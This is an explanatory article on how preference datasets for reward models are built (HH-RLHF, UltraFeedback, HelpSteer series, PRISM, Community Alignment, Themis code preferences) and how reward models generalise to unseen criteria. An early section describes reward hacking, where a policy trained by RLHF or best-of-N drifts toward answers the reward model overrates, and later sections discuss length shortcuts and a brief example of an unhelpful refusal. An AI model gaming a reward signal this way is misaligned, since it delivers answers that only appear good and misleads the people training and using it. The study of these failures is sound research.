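# What goes into preference datasets, and how reward models generalise to criteria they were not trained on

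## What does a reward model learn from, and when is a criterion new to it?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer. Developers of language models train one because they have no formula for much of what they want from an answer. A test suite can check whether a function returns the right number, but there is no comparable test for whether an explanation is clear or whether a refusal was the right reply to a worrying request. People can usually still tell which of two answers is better, and a reward model learns from many such comparisons to score answers that nobody has compared.

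Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, known as the policy, generates answers and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting point. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates N answers to the same prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Both methods favour high-scoring answers whether or not the scores are deserved, so they tend to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking.

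A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The chosen answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected answer says that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The pair doesn't record why one answer was preferred. The chosen answer is more accurate, but it is also more formal and four words longer.

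### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from such pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule published in 1952. Let d be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The rule gives the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer as the logistic function of d:

P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Say the two answers score 2.0 and 0.5. Then d is 1.5, e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the probability is 1/1.22, or about 0.82. Scores of 101.5 and 100 give the same result because only the difference counts, so a single score has no meaning by itself. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change how well the model fits the data, so the pairs alone give no basis for comparing scores across prompts.

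Training lowers the average of a loss over all pairs, and the loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log P = log(1 + e^(−d))

At a gap of 1.5 the loss is 0.20. It rises to 0.69 when the model scores both responses equally, and to 1.70 when it scores the rejected response higher by 1.5. Wrongly ranked pairs therefore change the model's weights most, though correctly ranked pairs still change them a little because the loss never quite reaches zero.

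A scalar reward model is a language model with one added linear layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number, the score. A generative reward model writes a judgement in text, often giving reasons first, and a program then extracts a score or a choice from the text. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an NVIDIA study, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) put the computation for a single generative judgement at over 100 times that for a scalar one.

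The extra computation improves judgement only in some cases. According to Lambert, a language model that is only instructed to act as a judge tends to do worse on the standard tests than a trained reward model. Wang and colleagues trained both generative and scalar models. On a test of telling correct answers from subtly wrong ones, their best generative model reached 75.1% and their best scalar model 73.7%, though the two started from different language models, so the comparison is not clean. In *Themis*, a study of reward models for code, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) found that scalar models did clearly better when the model had to score one program at a time with no reference solution. They attributed part of the gap to the coarseness of scores written as text.

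### Why the make-up of the data matters

The loss rewards any way of ranking the training pairs correctly, including a wrong way. A very small model shows how. Let the score be a times correctness plus b times length, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and length is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Suppose that in every training pair the chosen answer is right and long, and the rejected answer is wrong and short. The gap is then a + b in every pair, and the loss depends on nothing else. Here are three settings with the same sum:

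| a | b | Training loss | Gap between a right short answer and a wrong long one (a − b) | Probability given to the right short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | +2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.13 | −2 | 0.12 |

The first model scores responses by correctness and the third by length, but no amount of further data of the same kind would distinguish them. The usual test on held-back pairs would not distinguish them either, because all three models rank every held-back pair correctly. Which model training produces depends on factors outside the data, such as the initial weights and which feature the network learns more easily.

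A small share of pairs in which the right answer is the shorter one is enough to distinguish the models. If one pair in ten is of that kind, b settles near 1.1 as training goes on while a keeps growing, so correctness outweighs length. This result is optimistic because it assumes that labels always follow correctness and that the model can measure correctness as easily as length. Neither assumption holds for a real network scoring real answers.

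Length in this example is a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the chosen answer but isn't the reason it was chosen. Real datasets also favour longer answers. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites counts in which the longer answer was chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs, and trained models favour longer answers even more strongly.

Eisenstein and colleagues showed the same indeterminacy in full-sized reward models. For each of three tasks, they trained 25 models that differed only in their random seeds, using five seeds for the initial training on general text, each combined with five for the later training on the task. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the same source, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different initial seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones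 more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since several of the 16 answers may be about equally good. But not all of it is, because models with other initial seeds also scored the picked answers well below the score from the model that picked them.

### Where the labels come from

The features that occur together in a dataset depend heavily on how its pairs were labelled. The most direct method is to ask people which answer is better. For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people compared each pair of answers, said which was better and by how much, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. Such labels reflect what people prefer when they compare answers, but also what they fail to notice.

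A dataset builder can also infer preferences from things people did for other reasons. When a programmer changes a file and the project merges the change, the new version becomes the chosen answer and the old version the rejected one. A builder can likewise rank a forum reply that the questioner accepted above one they did not. These actions are plentiful and come from people with a stake in the outcome, but nobody recorded the reasons for them. Paul and colleagues treat merging as implicit human approval. They had several language models check each change and discarded changes with mixed or unclear purposes.

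A language model can judge the responses instead. The widely used datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar took their labels from GPT-4. This is cheap and consistent, but it limits the quality of the labels. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA note that GPT-4 agreed with the reference labels of one standard test only 86% of the time, and that it favours its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it.

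For some criteria, a measurement can replace judgement. Running two programs shows which one passes the tests, and which one is faster or needs less memory. The same approach works outside code for any instruction that a few lines of code can check. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert gives the example of a request to describe the ocean in lowercase letters only. The builder samples one answer with the lowercase instruction and one without it, then marks the one that follows it as preferred. The label is exact, but only for the property that the code checks.

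Finally, a builder can create a pair by adding errors to a good answer. Paul and colleagues inserted bugs into working code for part of their training data. For the *RM-Bench* test, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had a language model add factual errors to correct answers. The two answers in each pair differ in little besides the errors, which leaves a reward model few shortcuts for telling them apart. The weakness is that a policy may make errors that nobody thought to add.

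*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, sorts reward signals more simply into human and automated feedback. The merged code change fits neither category well, because a person made the choice and a pipeline turned that choice into a reward signal.

### Four kinds of novelty

A criterion is a standard for judging answers, such as correctness, safety or readability. It is new to a reward model, or unseen, if none of the pairs in the model's training data were labelled by it. The model may still have learned about an unseen criterion indirectly. Pairs labelled for correctness may also differ in readability, because a bug fix often tidies the surrounding code. A reward model also usually starts as a language model already trained on a lot of text about readable code. Good performance on an unseen criterion can come from either source, or from a criterion prompt, which is text that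 specifies what to judge by.

Three other things can be new while the criterion stays the same. The subject can change, such as from everyday chat to mathematics. The language can change, such as from English to Korean or from Python to Ruby. The answers can also come from a new source and have a different style. For example, a reward model that learned from human-written programs may have to score a language model's programs. This last change is hard to avoid in RLHF, because the policy changes during training and its answers move away from those in the dataset even when the prompts do not.

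Published experiments classify kinds of novelty differently. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) separates a shift in the prompts from a shift in the answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) treats paraphrase and translation into French or Spanish as changes of wording, and contrasts both with a move from chat to mathematics and code. A single shift can also combine several kinds of novelty. Going from Python contest solutions to Ruby code in working projects changes both the programming language and the source, so a drop in accuracy would not show which change caused it.

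Subject and criterion are especially easy to confuse. The annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference judged code partly by its comments and style, whereas each code question in RM-Bench has a right answer that passes the unit tests and a wrong one that fails them. Both datasets cover code, but training a reward model on the first and testing it on the second changes the criterion.

### How tests measure a reward model

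The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. The measure ignores how far apart the two scores are. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy that named the wrong quantum effect. Pairwise accuracy counts this pair as fully correct, although under Bradley-Terry the gap implies a probability of just over 50% that the correct sentence is preferred. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66, higher than the correct one.

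Best-of-N accuracy is stricter because the right answer must outscore all the wrong ones in its group. The main part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets one right answer against three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. Neither measure can be calculated from the other. A model that wins 80% of the single comparisons could get anywhere from 40 to 80% of such groups right, depending on how many of its errors fall in the same groups.

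*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the original test, uses pairs of answers from ordinary chat, trick questions, safety, and reasoning in mathematics and code. By 2025 the best models scored above 95% on it. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA also found that right and wrong answers to the mathematics questions had their final results marked in different formats, so a model could use the format to pick the right answer.

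RM-Bench covers similar subjects but controls for style. Each right and each wrong answer comes in three versions (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting), and the test compares every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the easy split, the styles match in the normal split, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the hard split. In the small model above, the result depends on a + b in the easy split, a in the normal split, and a − b in the hard split. A model that judged only by length and formatting would get every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong.

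JudgeBench, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), tests language models as judges. Each pair they judge contains a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, both from the same language model, to a hard question on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, and gets no credit for the pair if its verdict changes. A judge that guessed at random each time would get credit for a quarter of the pairs.

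These four tests are still in use, and *RM-OPD* (October 2026) reports results on all of them. Their labels mostly follow correctness, safety and instruction following, so a model could lead on all four without having to rank two correct programs by memory use. *RM-OPD* also uses the test from Themis, whose pairs cover five criteria for code, including memory use.

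## How are general preference datasets collected, and what do they ask people to judge?

General preference datasets cover everyday chatbot requests, such as drafting a letter or planning a trip. Few of these requests have one right answer, so a reward model learns whatever criteria the labellers used to choose between responses. Dataset builders influence those criteria through the question they ask. Between 2022 and 2024, they went from asking about two criteria to four and then five, before returning to a single overall preference.

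### From two criteria to five and back to one

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, the first open dataset of human preferences for a general-purpose assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two answers at every turn. In one task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, so the answer they rejected is treated as the better one in training. The researchers told the workers that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. When the researchers labelled about 320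 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

Separate tasks for helpfulness and harmlessness made sense because the two criteria often conflict. For example, refusing to answer a student's history question is harmless but unhelpful. Reward models trained mainly on one criterion did much worse than chance on the other.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead of human labellers. It took 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets and had four models, drawn from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (knowing what one doesn't know and expressing the uncertainty) and helpfulness. Scoring these separately was meant to make each judgement less ambiguous. GPT-4 also received a written standard for each score, and all four answers to a prompt at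 once.

To train a reward model, Cui and colleagues averaged each answer's four scores and used the averages to choose the better answer in each pair, so the pairs don't record the separate criteria. Say one answer scores 5, 2, 3 and 5, in the order above, and another scores 3, 4, 4 and 3. The averages are 3.75 and 3.5, so the first becomes the chosen answer even though it is less truthful and less honest. The reward model trained on averaged scores was somewhat more accurate than one trained on a single overall score from GPT-4 on one of four test sets (65.2% against 62.0%), and about equally accurate on the rest. But GPT-4 gave the overall scores one answer at a time and scored the separate criteria with the answers side by side, which may explain the gain.

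NVIDIA's HelpSteer series went back to human labellers. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, wanted to keep reward models from learning length as a shortcut. About 200 annotators in the United States therefore rated answers from 0 to 4 on five criteria:

- helpfulness, the overall judgement
- correctness, meaning all the relevant facts and no errors
- coherence, meaning consistent and clear expression
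- complexity, meaning how much expertise it would take to write the answer
- verbosity, meaning the amount of detail

One person rated each answer. Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness, 0.63 with coherence, and about 0.25 with both complexity and verbosity. Together, these four attributes explained 73% of the variance in helpfulness. The rest comes from noise and anything the four attributes don't cover.

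The second version, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), kept the five criteria but required at least three annotators per answer. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which counts a two-step disagreement four times as much as a one-step disagreement. Agreement on helpfulness was initially only 0.47. Clearer instructions, the removal of unreliable annotators and a final filter raised it to 0.79, but this meant discarding about half of all the annotations. Agreement on coherence and complexity ended at only 0.43. For coherence, this may be partly because newer models rarely write incoherent answers. Most coherence scores were close to the maximum, and kappa tends to be low when scores vary little.

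In the newer models' answers, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness also rose to 0.94, while the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity fell to 0.06. A reward model trained to predict helpfulness on these answers therefore learns to predict something very close to correctness.

Bradley-Terry training needs comparisons, and early trials that derived them from the difference between two ratings gave relatively poor reward models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) therefore returned to one overall preference, releasing further labels from the same annotation work, which recorded which answer annotators preferred and by how much. Two answers can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness while one is still better, and among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently preferred one answer 45.5% of the time.

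The guidelines listed the criteria in order of priority: instruction-following, correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators used their own judgement to combine them, whereas UltraFeedback took an average across criteria.

| Dataset | Size | Labeller | What the labeller judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness | Crowdworkers, mostly in the US | Helpfulness or harmlessness, in separate tasks |
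| UltraFeedback (2023) | 255,864 answers to 63,967 prompts | GPT-4 | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| HelpSteer (2023) | 37,120 answers | About 200 US annotators, one per answer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts | About 1,000 US annotators, at least three per answer | The same five |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 7,118 pairs after filtering | Three to five annotators for most pairs | One overall preference |
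| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs, including ties | More than 6,400 annotators, three to five per pair | One overall preference |

### HelpSteer3-Preference, step by step

HelpSteer3-Preference applies the same method to a wider range of tasks. Wang and colleagues took its prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real conversations. ShareGPT consists of chats that ChatGPT users volunteered up to April 2023. WildChat is about ten times as large and runs to April 2024.

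| Subset | Pairs | Source of prompts | Extra requirement for annotators | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat | None | 0.896 |
| STEM | 4,918 | WildChat | A degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

The Code subset spans 14 programming languages, with Python at 38%. The Multilingual subset spans 13 natural languages, with Chinese at 30%.

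Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. If the prompt came from the middle of a conversation, models from the pool also rewrote the assistant's earlier turns, because the builders wanted no text from ChatGPT in the dataset. The rewriting occasionally made a conversation unnatural. Annotators judged only the final answers.

Annotators had to skip requests for unsafe content, and requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, regardless of the user's purpose. The dataset therefore hardly covers harmlessness, which was half of the design of HH-RLHF. Safety would be close to an unseen criterion for a reward model trained on this dataset alone.

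The annotators came from 77 countries and regions, though more than half of those for the General subset were in the United States. They could search the web but not use language models. Scale AI managed the annotators for the General, STEM and Code subsets, and another company, Translated, managed those for the Multilingual subset. The first three subsets contain many firm preferences, whereas judgements in the Multilingual subset cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

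Each annotator first rated both answers on five scales much like those of HelpSteer, and then compared them. The comparison scale ran from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). It had no zero, because the builders wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of declaring a tie. Annotators could also mark a pair as having no valid answer.

The guidelines here also rank the criteria, with overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then coherence and clarity. Annotators should weigh errors by their effect rather than their number. In the guidelines' example, the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, and an answer with the right winner but the wrong date and city ranks above one with the right date and city but the wrong winner. Annotators should use length and complexity only to break ties, with a slight preference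 for the shorter answer.

The annotators' written explanations suggest which criteria they used. About half contain a word related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and about half contain one related to coherence. Almost a third mention length or detail. These counts rely on short word lists, so the true shares are probably higher. Annotators seem to have considered length more often than they should have for a tie-breaker, although a word like "detailed" can also refer to completeness.

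### What the agreement filter removes

Finally, Wang and colleagues combined the three to five judgements of each pair into one label. They dropped the pair if any annotator said that neither answer was valid. Otherwise they kept the three judgements closest to one another, and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. The label is the average of the three, rounded to the nearest whole number. They kept pairs labelled 0 in the published dataset but left them out when training reward models.

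In an invented example, a user wants the phases of the Moon explained to a ten-year-old. The first answer is accurate but reads like a textbook, and the second is easy to follow but gets the length of the cycle wrong. Three annotators care most about the error and answer −2, −2 and −1. The other two think an explanation a child can't follow has failed at the task, and they answer 2 and 3. The first three scores are the closest together. They span one point and average −1.67, so the label is −2, a clear preference for the first answer even though the annotators split three to two.

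Small changes in who judges the pair can change the outcome. If only four annotators judge it and their scores are −2, −1, 2 and 3, any three of those scores span at least four points, so the pair is dropped. If three annotators score it −1, −1 and 1, the average is −0.33, which rounds to 0, so the pair isn't used for training.

For every pair that reaches training, all three retained judgements favour the same answer. The scale has no zero, so judgements on opposite sides can be within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1, and the average of three judgements that mix these two values always rounds to a label of 0.

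The weighted kappa for HelpSteer3-Preference is 0.89, but it describes only the judgements the filter kept, and the filter alone can produce a figure nearly that high. Suppose three annotators ignore the answers and each pick one of the six labels at random. All three favour the same answer in a quarter of the pairs, and only those pairs reach training. Within them, the squared difference between two judgements averages 4/3, compared with 28/3 for two judgements drawn from the whole scale. Weighted kappa is one minus the ratio of the first number to the second, or about 0.86.

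Other figures show that real annotators do much better than guessing. Wang and colleagues report agreement at each stage of filtering for HelpSteer2-Preference, which used almost the same filter. Kappa was 0.49 on the raw judgements, 0.84 after outlying judgements and widely split pairs were removed, and 0.88 when pairs labelled 0 were also excluded. The filter removed 10% of the pairs for disagreement, and 22% of the remaining pairs were labelled 0. If three annotators had judged at random, three quarters of the pairs would have been lost. So people agreed moderately well about which answer was better and by how much, and the filter raised the measured agreement from there.

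Whether the filter does harm depends on why people disagreed. If one annotator missed a factual error that the others caught, dropping their judgement makes the label more accurate. If the annotators all saw the same strengths and weaknesses but weighed them differently, as in the Moon example, the filter discards information about what people want. When Wang and colleagues set the threshold for HelpSteer2, they noted that differences can come from subjectivity or individual preference as well as from misunderstanding the task.

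Filtering for agreement may also make it harder for a reward model to learn how much each criterion counts. Annotators are more likely to disagree when the criteria conflict, for instance when the more accurate answer is harder to read, than when one answer is better in every respect. The filter would therefore remove a disproportionate number of these conflicting comparisons, which the reward model needs in order to learn the weights, as the small model of correctness and length showed. The ranked guidelines limit this loss because annotators who apply the same order of priorities will agree even when criteria conflict. But their agreement partly reflects the builders' priorities rather than what the annotators would have chosen themselves.

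### Datasets that record who preferred what

Two datasets are designed to measure disagreement. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants born in 75 countries and gave them no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, values and how they thought a language model should behave. Each then held about six conversations: two on any topic, two on something important to them and two on something controversial in their community.

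Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores wouldn't anchor later ones. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers per turn. At the end, participants rated that model on separate criteria, including fluency, factuality, safety, creativity and fit with their values, and said how much each had mattered to their choice. The resulting dataset has 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated answers, each linked to a participant's profile.

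The survey gives direct evidence that people disagree about how much some criteria matter. Participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. The importance of a model reflecting their own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. But their survey answers were only weakly related to the ratings they gave after a conversation, so asking people for their criteria in advance doesn't replace observing their choices.

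The preferred model also depended on who was judging. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this may reflect what people talked about, since they chose their own topics. In a few cases, however, different people asked the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed between people who asked the same question.

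Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, was designed to include such overlap. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose the best of four answers. The current version contains 233,319 choices, two thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same set of answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, and annotators explained 44% of the choices in writing. Unlike PRISM's participants, they didn't rate separate criteria, so those explanations are the main record of why they chose as they did.

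PRISM also records more about each person than Community Alignment does. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026), which uses both datasets to study memorisation, counts 77 items of information per participant in PRISM and 28 in Community Alignment. PRISM has a further 14 items about the conversations, turns and answers.

Knowing who chose an answer is of limited use if the candidate answers are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on faith and others a secular one, but their choices can't show that difference if every candidate is secular. The researchers measured how often answers to everyday prompts lack this variety, based on the contrast between traditional and secular values used in international surveys. When a model wrote four answers independently,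 at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, compared with 60% when a single instruction asked for four answers that represent diverse values.

They then tested whether a wider choice of answers helps training. Starting from PRISM's prompts, they had GPT-4o choose the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition, and trained language models on its choices. With PRISM's original answers, the trained models beat their starting versions about as often as expected by chance, even though the answers came from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied answers from one model, the trained models won about 70 to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, so these win rates measure how well the preference was learned, not whether people would like the outcome.

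Community Alignment therefore paired the opening prompt of each conversation with three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary one. HelpSteer3-Preference relies on its pool of 17 models for variety. The pool ranges from very small models to large ones, so the answers probably differ a lot in correctness, but the PRISM result suggests that they may differ little in the values they express.

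## How are preference datasets for code built, and which qualities do they cover?

Test results have become the main reward signal for code because a computer can check whether a program gives the right outputs, but they don't measure many of the code's other qualities.

Tests can label a pair of programs only for correctness, and only if the programs differ on some tested input. If both pass every test, the tests give no reason to prefer either, even when one takes a hundred times as long to run or lets an attacker read the database. Tests can also miss correctness errors, such as a function accepting input it should reject, because test inputs are usually well formed.

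The program also has to run by itself, but Paul and colleagues note that code that doesn't depend on other files, libraries or services is very rare in practice. In Go, Rust and Swift, the compiler works on whole modules, so a single file often won't compile alone. Someone also has to write the tests. Language models can do this, but builders often use generated solutions to check the generated tests and the same tests to check the solutions, so a mistake common to both goes unnoticed.

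Other tools can check some of the remaining criteria, such as speed and security. Timing two programs also requires code that runs, and the result varies with whatever else the machine is doing. A static analyser, which searches source code for known patterns without running it, can flag some insecure or untidy code, but it misses vulnerabilities that depend on other parts of the project or on what happens at run time.

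### Five criteria for code

Paul and colleagues built Themis-CodePreference, the largest open collection of code preferences, to cover more than correctness. Their instructions to the reward model define five criteria:

- functional correctness: the algorithm is right, follows the specification and handles edge cases
- execution efficiency: the code runs fast, for instance because it avoids unnecessary computation or caches results
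- memory efficiency: the code uses little memory, avoids leaks and manages resources well
- readability and maintainability: the code has clear names, consistent formatting, separate modules, and comments where necessary
- security: the code checks its input, encodes its output and handles errors properly

The criteria overlap, since a check that rejects malformed input can improve both correctness and security. They also conflict, since a cache makes a program faster but uses more memory. Paul and colleagues therefore looked for pairs in which one version is better than the other on a single criterion.

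### From a commit to a preference pair

Their largest source is commits on the code-hosting site GitHub. A commit is a saved change to a project's files, with a message describing it. In an invented example, a Python project has a function that counts the errors in a log file:

```python
def count_errors(path):
    with open(path) as log:
        lines = log.readlines()
    return sum("ERROR" in line for line in lines)
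```

This version loads the whole file into memory before counting. A programmer changes it to read one line at a time:

```python
def count_errors(path):
    with open(path) as log:
        return sum("ERROR" in line for line in log)
```

The commit message is "Lazy load log lines to reduce memory footprint".

The pipeline starts by querying a public archive of GitHub for commits that change exactly one file in a repository with one of 12 open licences. It skips commits with uninformative messages, such as "initial commit" and "various updates". According to the dataset card, *Themis-Git-Commits*, the repository must also have at least 15 stars (a rough measure of popularity), five contributors and ten reported issues. A further step removes near-duplicate files. The raw pool holds about 28 million commits.

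Next, language models propose search terms for each criterion. The list for memory efficiency includes "lazy load" and "memory footprint", so the invented commit matches twice. Other terms are much less specific, such as "feature" and "enhancement" for correctness, or "hash" for execution efficiency, which could equally describe a security fix. The search results are used to train a small classifier for each criterion, and the classifiers then select the commits they assign to a criterion with high confidence.

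The pipeline then checks each commit against an archive of pull requests, which are requests for a project to accept a set of changes. It keeps a commit only if the project merged the pull request and nobody later reverted the commit. The dataset card, however, places this check before the classifiers. Paul and colleagues give the number of merged commits as about 3 million in the paper and about 8 million on their project page.

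Several language models then review each remaining change. Each model receives the old file, the new file, the commit message and a warning that the message may be inaccurate. It summarises the change and scores it from 1 to 5 on how much it improves the criterion and how specific it is to that criterion. A 1 means no improvement or an overall decline, a 3 means a slight improvement, and a 5 means a large improvement with almost no unrelated edits. The invented commit should score well, but it should score lower if the programmer had also renamed a dozen variables and fixed a bug elsewhere in the file. The models' consensus could then remove it as a change with several purposes.

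A preference pair also needs a prompt, which a commit doesn't have, so a language model reads both versions and writes one. It is instructed to use one of five styles, such as a web search, a contest problem or a question on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and to write a prompt from which an experienced developer could arrive at either version "with equal likelihood". For the invented commit, the prompt might be "python count lines containing ERROR in log file". Mentioning that the file is too large for memory would give away the answer.

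Finally, language models vote repeatedly on the two versions, and their consensus determines the preference label. If they favour the new version, it becomes the chosen answer and the old one the rejected answer, with memory efficiency as the criterion.

The pipeline can label code that is hard to run, including on criteria that tests don't measure. But the human approval behind each label is indirect. A maintainer who merges a pull request accepts all its changes together, perhaps without considering a criterion such as memory use. The claim that the new version is better on that criterion comes mainly from the commit message and the language models.

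The rule about prompts also causes a problem for bug fixes. Suppose the old version of a function crashes on an empty file. If the prompt mentions empty files, only the new version satisfies it, but if the prompt leaves them out, the old version arguably does what the user asked. Making the prompt more even-handed therefore removes information about why one answer is correct.

Commits may introduce shortcuts too. A bug fix often adds a check, so the better version may tend to be longer. In the invented commit, the better version is shorter, and some readers would also find it clearer. A reward model could use length or clarity to rank that pair correctly without learning anything about memory.

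### What the training data contains

Themis-CodePreference has 354,010 pairs, of which just over a third come from commits.

| Source | Pairs | Share | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub commits | 126,586 | 36% | A change that a project merged and language models endorsed |
| CodeR-Pile | 77,153 | 22% | Relevance to a search query |
| Deliberately bugged answers | 54,969 | 16% | Bugs that a language model added to the rejected answer |
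| ProSec | 37,690 | 11% | A synthetic vulnerability and its fix |
| Venus | 21,784 | 6% | Measured run time or memory use |
| CodeNet | 16,819 | 5% | Measured run time or memory use, for two programs by the same contestant |
| Five smaller sources | 19,009 | 5% | Tests, measured run time or synthetic security fixes |

These labels come from commits, search matches, deliberate flaws and measurements. None comes from a person who compared two programs and said which was better, though commits come closest.

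CodeR-Pile is a dataset for training code search. In each pair, the chosen code comes from the document that matches a query, and the rejected code from one of the ten closest wrong matches. Because the rejected code may be correct for a different task, these pairs teach a reward model to recognise whether code answers the request, which is only part of functional correctness.

To create the bugged answers, a language model receives a problem with a working solution and adds errors to the solution. It may add logic errors and small syntax errors, but not security holes or memory leaks. It must preserve the code's appearance as far as possible, without variable names or comments that hint at the bug. These rules prevent some obvious shortcuts for telling the answers apart and keep the comparison to correctness. The label still depends on the original solution being correct and the added bug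 being real. If the supposed bug never affects the output, the two answers don't really differ in correctness.

The Venus and CodeNet pairs have the most objective labels. Paul and colleagues kept only pairs in which the chosen program was at least five times as efficient as the other, which makes measurement noise almost irrelevant. Gaps this large often come from a different algorithm rather than from careful tuning. The filter also excludes pairs in which one program is only 20% faster, the kind of difference a reward model may have to judge between two competent answers.

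The criteria also differ in how many types of source their labels come from. Correctness labels come from commits, inserted bugs and tests, while security labels come from commits and synthetic fixes. Readability labels seem to come almost entirely from commits, because the other sources label relevance, bugs, vulnerabilities, speed or memory use. Any bias in how the pipeline identifies readability improvements would therefore affect nearly all the training data for that criterion.

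### A test from the same pipeline

Paul and colleagues built a test, Themis-CodeRewardBench, alongside the training data. It has 8,866 pairs in eight programming languages and combines five sets of commits, one per criterion, with 14 sets from earlier work. Adding up the sets gives the following counts:

| Criterion | C | C++ | C# | Go | Java | JavaScript | Python | Ruby | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
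| Functional correctness | 302 | 895 | 42 | 552 | 913 | 548 | 1,018 | 508 | 4,778 |
| Execution efficiency | 4 | 466 | 21 | 15 | 55 | 39 | 667 | 42 | 1,309 |
| Memory efficiency | 75 | 43 | 8 | 12 | 87 | 28 | 26 | 10 | 289 |
| Readability and maintainability | 13 | 24 | 80 | 101 | 257 | 325 | 493 | 206 | 1,499 |
| Security | 45 | 43 | 37 | 46 | 155 | 144 | 362 | 159 | 991 |

Some combinations of language and criterion have too few pairs to use. Memory efficiency in C# has only eight, and a model that guessed would get at least six right about one time in seven. The totals by criterion are more reliable. For a model with 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points for memory efficiency and under one point for correctness. The overall score counts every pair equally, so correctness makes up 54% of it and memory efficiency only 3%.

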